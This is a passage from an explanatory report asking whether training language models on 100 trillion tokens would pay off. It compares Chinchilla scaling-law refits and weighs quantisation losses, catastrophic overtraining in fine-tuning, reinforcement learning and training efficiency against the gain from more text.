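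That estimate is probably too high by a factor of about two. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI recovered data on 240 of the original training runs from a published chart by matching the colour of each dot to the loss scale, then fitted the formula again. They found two errors. The exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the term 17% too large at 100 trillion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The new constants fit 90% of the runs better. They also imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the old ones implied about 70.

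Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a third set of constants to Hoffmann's runs on C4 text, and it gives almost the same gain as the refit:

| Constants | B | β | Term at 15 trillion (nats) | At 36 trillion | At 100 trillion | Gain from 15 to 100 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Original, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
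| C4 runs | 1,488 | 0.3527 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 2024 refit | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Going from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens to 100 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.007 to 0.016 nats. Under the refit, unlimited text would lower it by at most another 0.016 nats.

The experiments behind these constants used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so 100 trillion is 200 times the longest run. Statistical error in the exponent matters little, since moving β by one standard error, while holding the term fixed at 100 billion tokens, changes the gain by about 0.001 nats. The greater risk is that the curve has the wrong shape. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Evaluating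 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* calls the formula's guidance robust, but that guidance concerns how to divide compute between parameters and text, and it can be right even if the predicted loss is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that every token is fresh and as useful as the average. Making four passes over 25 trillion tokens instead would reduce the gain by only about 0.001 nats or less, because the effective-data formula treats them as worth about 93 trillion fresh tokens. Nobody knows how much the gain would shrink if the developer had to make up the shortfall with lower-quality pages.

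### More text or a larger model

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 6.7 times as much compute as training it on 15 trillion. According to the refit, a model with 130 billion parameters would reach the same loss as the 100-trillion-token run on only 15 trillion tokens, with 1.9 times the compute. With the constants as printed, the larger model would need about 340 billion parameters and 4.8 times the compute, which is still less than 6.7 times.

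The 70-billion-parameter model takes less compute to run, which would offset the extra compute used to train it after about 250 trillion tokens of use according to the refitted constants, or 22 trillion according to the printed ones. A very popular chatbot could reach either total, but most models would not.

### What a small fall in loss can bring

Loss is an average over all tokens, and a model already predicts many of them almost perfectly. If the whole gain of 0.016 nats came from one token in a hundred, the model would give those tokens nearly five times their previous probability. If those tokens were the decisive steps in a proof or a program, the improvement could be large.

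The predicted gain from 100 trillion tokens is between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap in loss between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the losses of the company's base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining but had no later training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91, a gap of 0.08. Users found the two models very different, and GPT-4 was the model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

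The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured its losses on company code that it had kept out of training, whereas the scaling law describes ordinary text. Pachocki also stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The formula therefore cannot be used to predict which new tasks a model trained on 100 trillion tokens could do.

### The gain after 4-bit quantisation

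If the Pythia law held, the added loss from quantisation would be many times larger than the gain from the extra text. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the main formula in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* gives a quantisation loss of 0.24 nats at 15 trillion tokens and 0.66 at 100 trillion. The extra text would lower the 16-bit model's loss by at most 0.035 nats but raise the quantisation loss by 0.42, so a model meant to run at 4 bits would perform better if training stopped at 15 trillion tokens.

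Measured losses from quantisation are far smaller than the law predicts, but a small 4-bit model may still benefit little from the extra text. For Qwen3-8B under GPTQ, the estimated loss from 4-bit quantisation rises by about 0.02 nats between 36 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 0.007 to 0.016 nats gained from the extra text. Better rounding, or a weaker effect of training length, would make the rise smaller. The two effects are close enough in size that a developer would have to measure both.

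### When longer pretraining harms later training

Developers fine-tune pretrained models as well as quantising them, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that too much pretraining can make fine-tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions.

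Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more training were always better. After fine-tuning, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on general tests of reasoning and knowledge, which put it level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to work with images, the checkpoints with more training kept improving at that task but forgot more of their other abilities.

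Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that fine-tuning does more damage to a model that has trained for longer, even when it changes the weights by the same amount. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did steadily more damage as training increased. The loss of the noisy models therefore fell at first, as the underlying models improved, and then rose. The 2024 quantisation laws describe the same pattern, with rounding errors in place of noise.

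Harm appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such harm in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. If the ratio sets the threshold, a run of 100 trillion tokens would put models with fewer than 40 billion parameters at risk, while a 70-billion-parameter model, at about 1,400 tokens per parameter, would be safe, but this is a guess from one model. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3-8B after about 4,500 tokens per parameter and got a useful assistant, although nobody can compare it with a version trained on fewer tokens.

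*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a different result for OLMo 2 1B, the next version of the small OLMo model. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens and found that the extra text helped less than they had hoped, perhaps because so small a model had run out of capacity. It lagged behind rival models before fine-tuning but was highly competitive afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long pretraining had made it fragile.

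Springer's OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate kept falling, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate is the main cause. They estimated sharpness, or sensitivity to small changes in the weights, in two models whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of training. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and climbed steeply once it fell. In one of the two models, SmolLM3, forgetting caused by fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Quantisation damage in SmolLM3 had followed the same course.

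The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. Rofin and colleagues say their evidence does not prove causation, and most of their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Developers can limit the harm from long pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning in smaller steps preserves more of a model's earlier abilities, even when the model learns the new data equally well. Pretraining with a higher learning rate, or with a shorter decline in the rate at the end, should also help. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), long pretraining harmed OLMo-1B checkpoints less when the researchers moved gradually from the old training objective to the new one, or mixed some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. But if fine-tuning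 is so cautious that the weights hardly change, the model may not learn the new task.

### Capability rose without much more text

Models' abilities improved quickly while datasets stalled, which suggests that a shortage of text was not holding them back. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score rose from 2% before OpenAI's o3 model to 24% after it, and to 40.7% by the end of 2025. It reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

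Over the same period, the largest disclosed training set grew from about 18 trillion tokens to 48 trillion, not all of them text. Under the scaling law, even growth from 15 trillion to 48 trillion would reduce loss by only 0.011 to 0.023 nats.

The comparison leaves out models without a published token count, one of which might have trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even if one did, the extra text would lower the loss by at most a few hundredths of a nat under the scaling law, so most of the improvement must have other causes. Besides pretraining, Todd lists reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and better software for agents.

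### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models with nearly equal pretraining losses. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the lead researcher on the 2020 scaling laws, replied to Pachocki's post. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests:

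| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. The same effect was smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because of pretraining, and its loss was 0.028 nats lower. At that rate, the 0.016 to 0.035 nat reduction in loss predicted for 100 trillion tokens would add about 6 to 12 points, roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in score between GPT-4o and o3. This conversion is crude because it uses one pair of models, assumes that a fall in loss on code adds as many points as an equal fall on general text, and ignores any improvement in GPT-4.5's later training.

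The o1 and o3 models also use more computing on each answer, writing out long chains of reasoning before they reply. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's charts for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rises with the compute used for both training and answering. The 22 points therefore come from the two methods combined.

An invented example shows how powerful repeated attempts can be. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out a correct solution. The probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

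1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

No plausible increase in training text would improve a single attempt as much. But the method needs a way to check answers, and the developer pays for all 50 attempts every time.

### Training efficiency

Better training methods can also replace extra text. Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold saving for Kimi K3. Suppose a developer used a similar saving to make a 70-billion-parameter model 2.5 times larger, at the same training cost and with the same 15 trillion tokens. By the refit, the loss would fall by 0.022 nats, compared with 0.016 nats from going to 100 trillion tokens, which would multiply the cost by 6.7. With the constants as printed, the extra text would reduce the loss more than the larger model would, but still at 6.7 times the cost.

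The roughly 50-fold saving that Magic reports over DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be worth much more, if other developers can match it at larger scale.

According to Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. This is another sign that strong models do not need enormous pretraining runs. Within that limit, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens could have at most 167 billion active parameters, even with no compute set aside for reinforcement learning. Anthropic could have done such a run, but only by using nearly all of the model's training compute for pretraining.

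### Pretraining as the base for later stages

Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and the later methods mostly as ways to harness it. Reinforcement learning should depend on the base model because it can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of containing a success to learn from. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in 100, the chance rises to 63%.

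OpenAI's experience with mathematics fits this view. The Free Press Journal reports that the company had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Its models then began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Better reinforcement learning may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the base model mattered a great deal.

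OpenAI's losses support both sides at different times. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the losses fell quickly. FrontierMath scores rose to about 40% during the flat period, and most of the remaining rise to 94% came in 2026, as OpenAI's base models were improving again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the recent fall as evidence that pretraining has not reached its limit. But OpenAI's test set is small, and a change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison between early and later models.

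Pretraining can improve without more text. Between GPT-4 and the model that began to solve open problems, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. According to the scaling law, expanding a model's training data from 15 trillion tokens to all the text in the world would lower its loss by only 0.03 to 0.08 nats. Even allowing for the different test data, more text alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15 nats. OpenAI attributes the sharp improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

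Text quality has made a large difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of a typical model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, while newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

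But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, enough to train on about 6 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. A run of 100 trillion tokens would need over 16,000 times as much text, so its developer would have to be much less selective.
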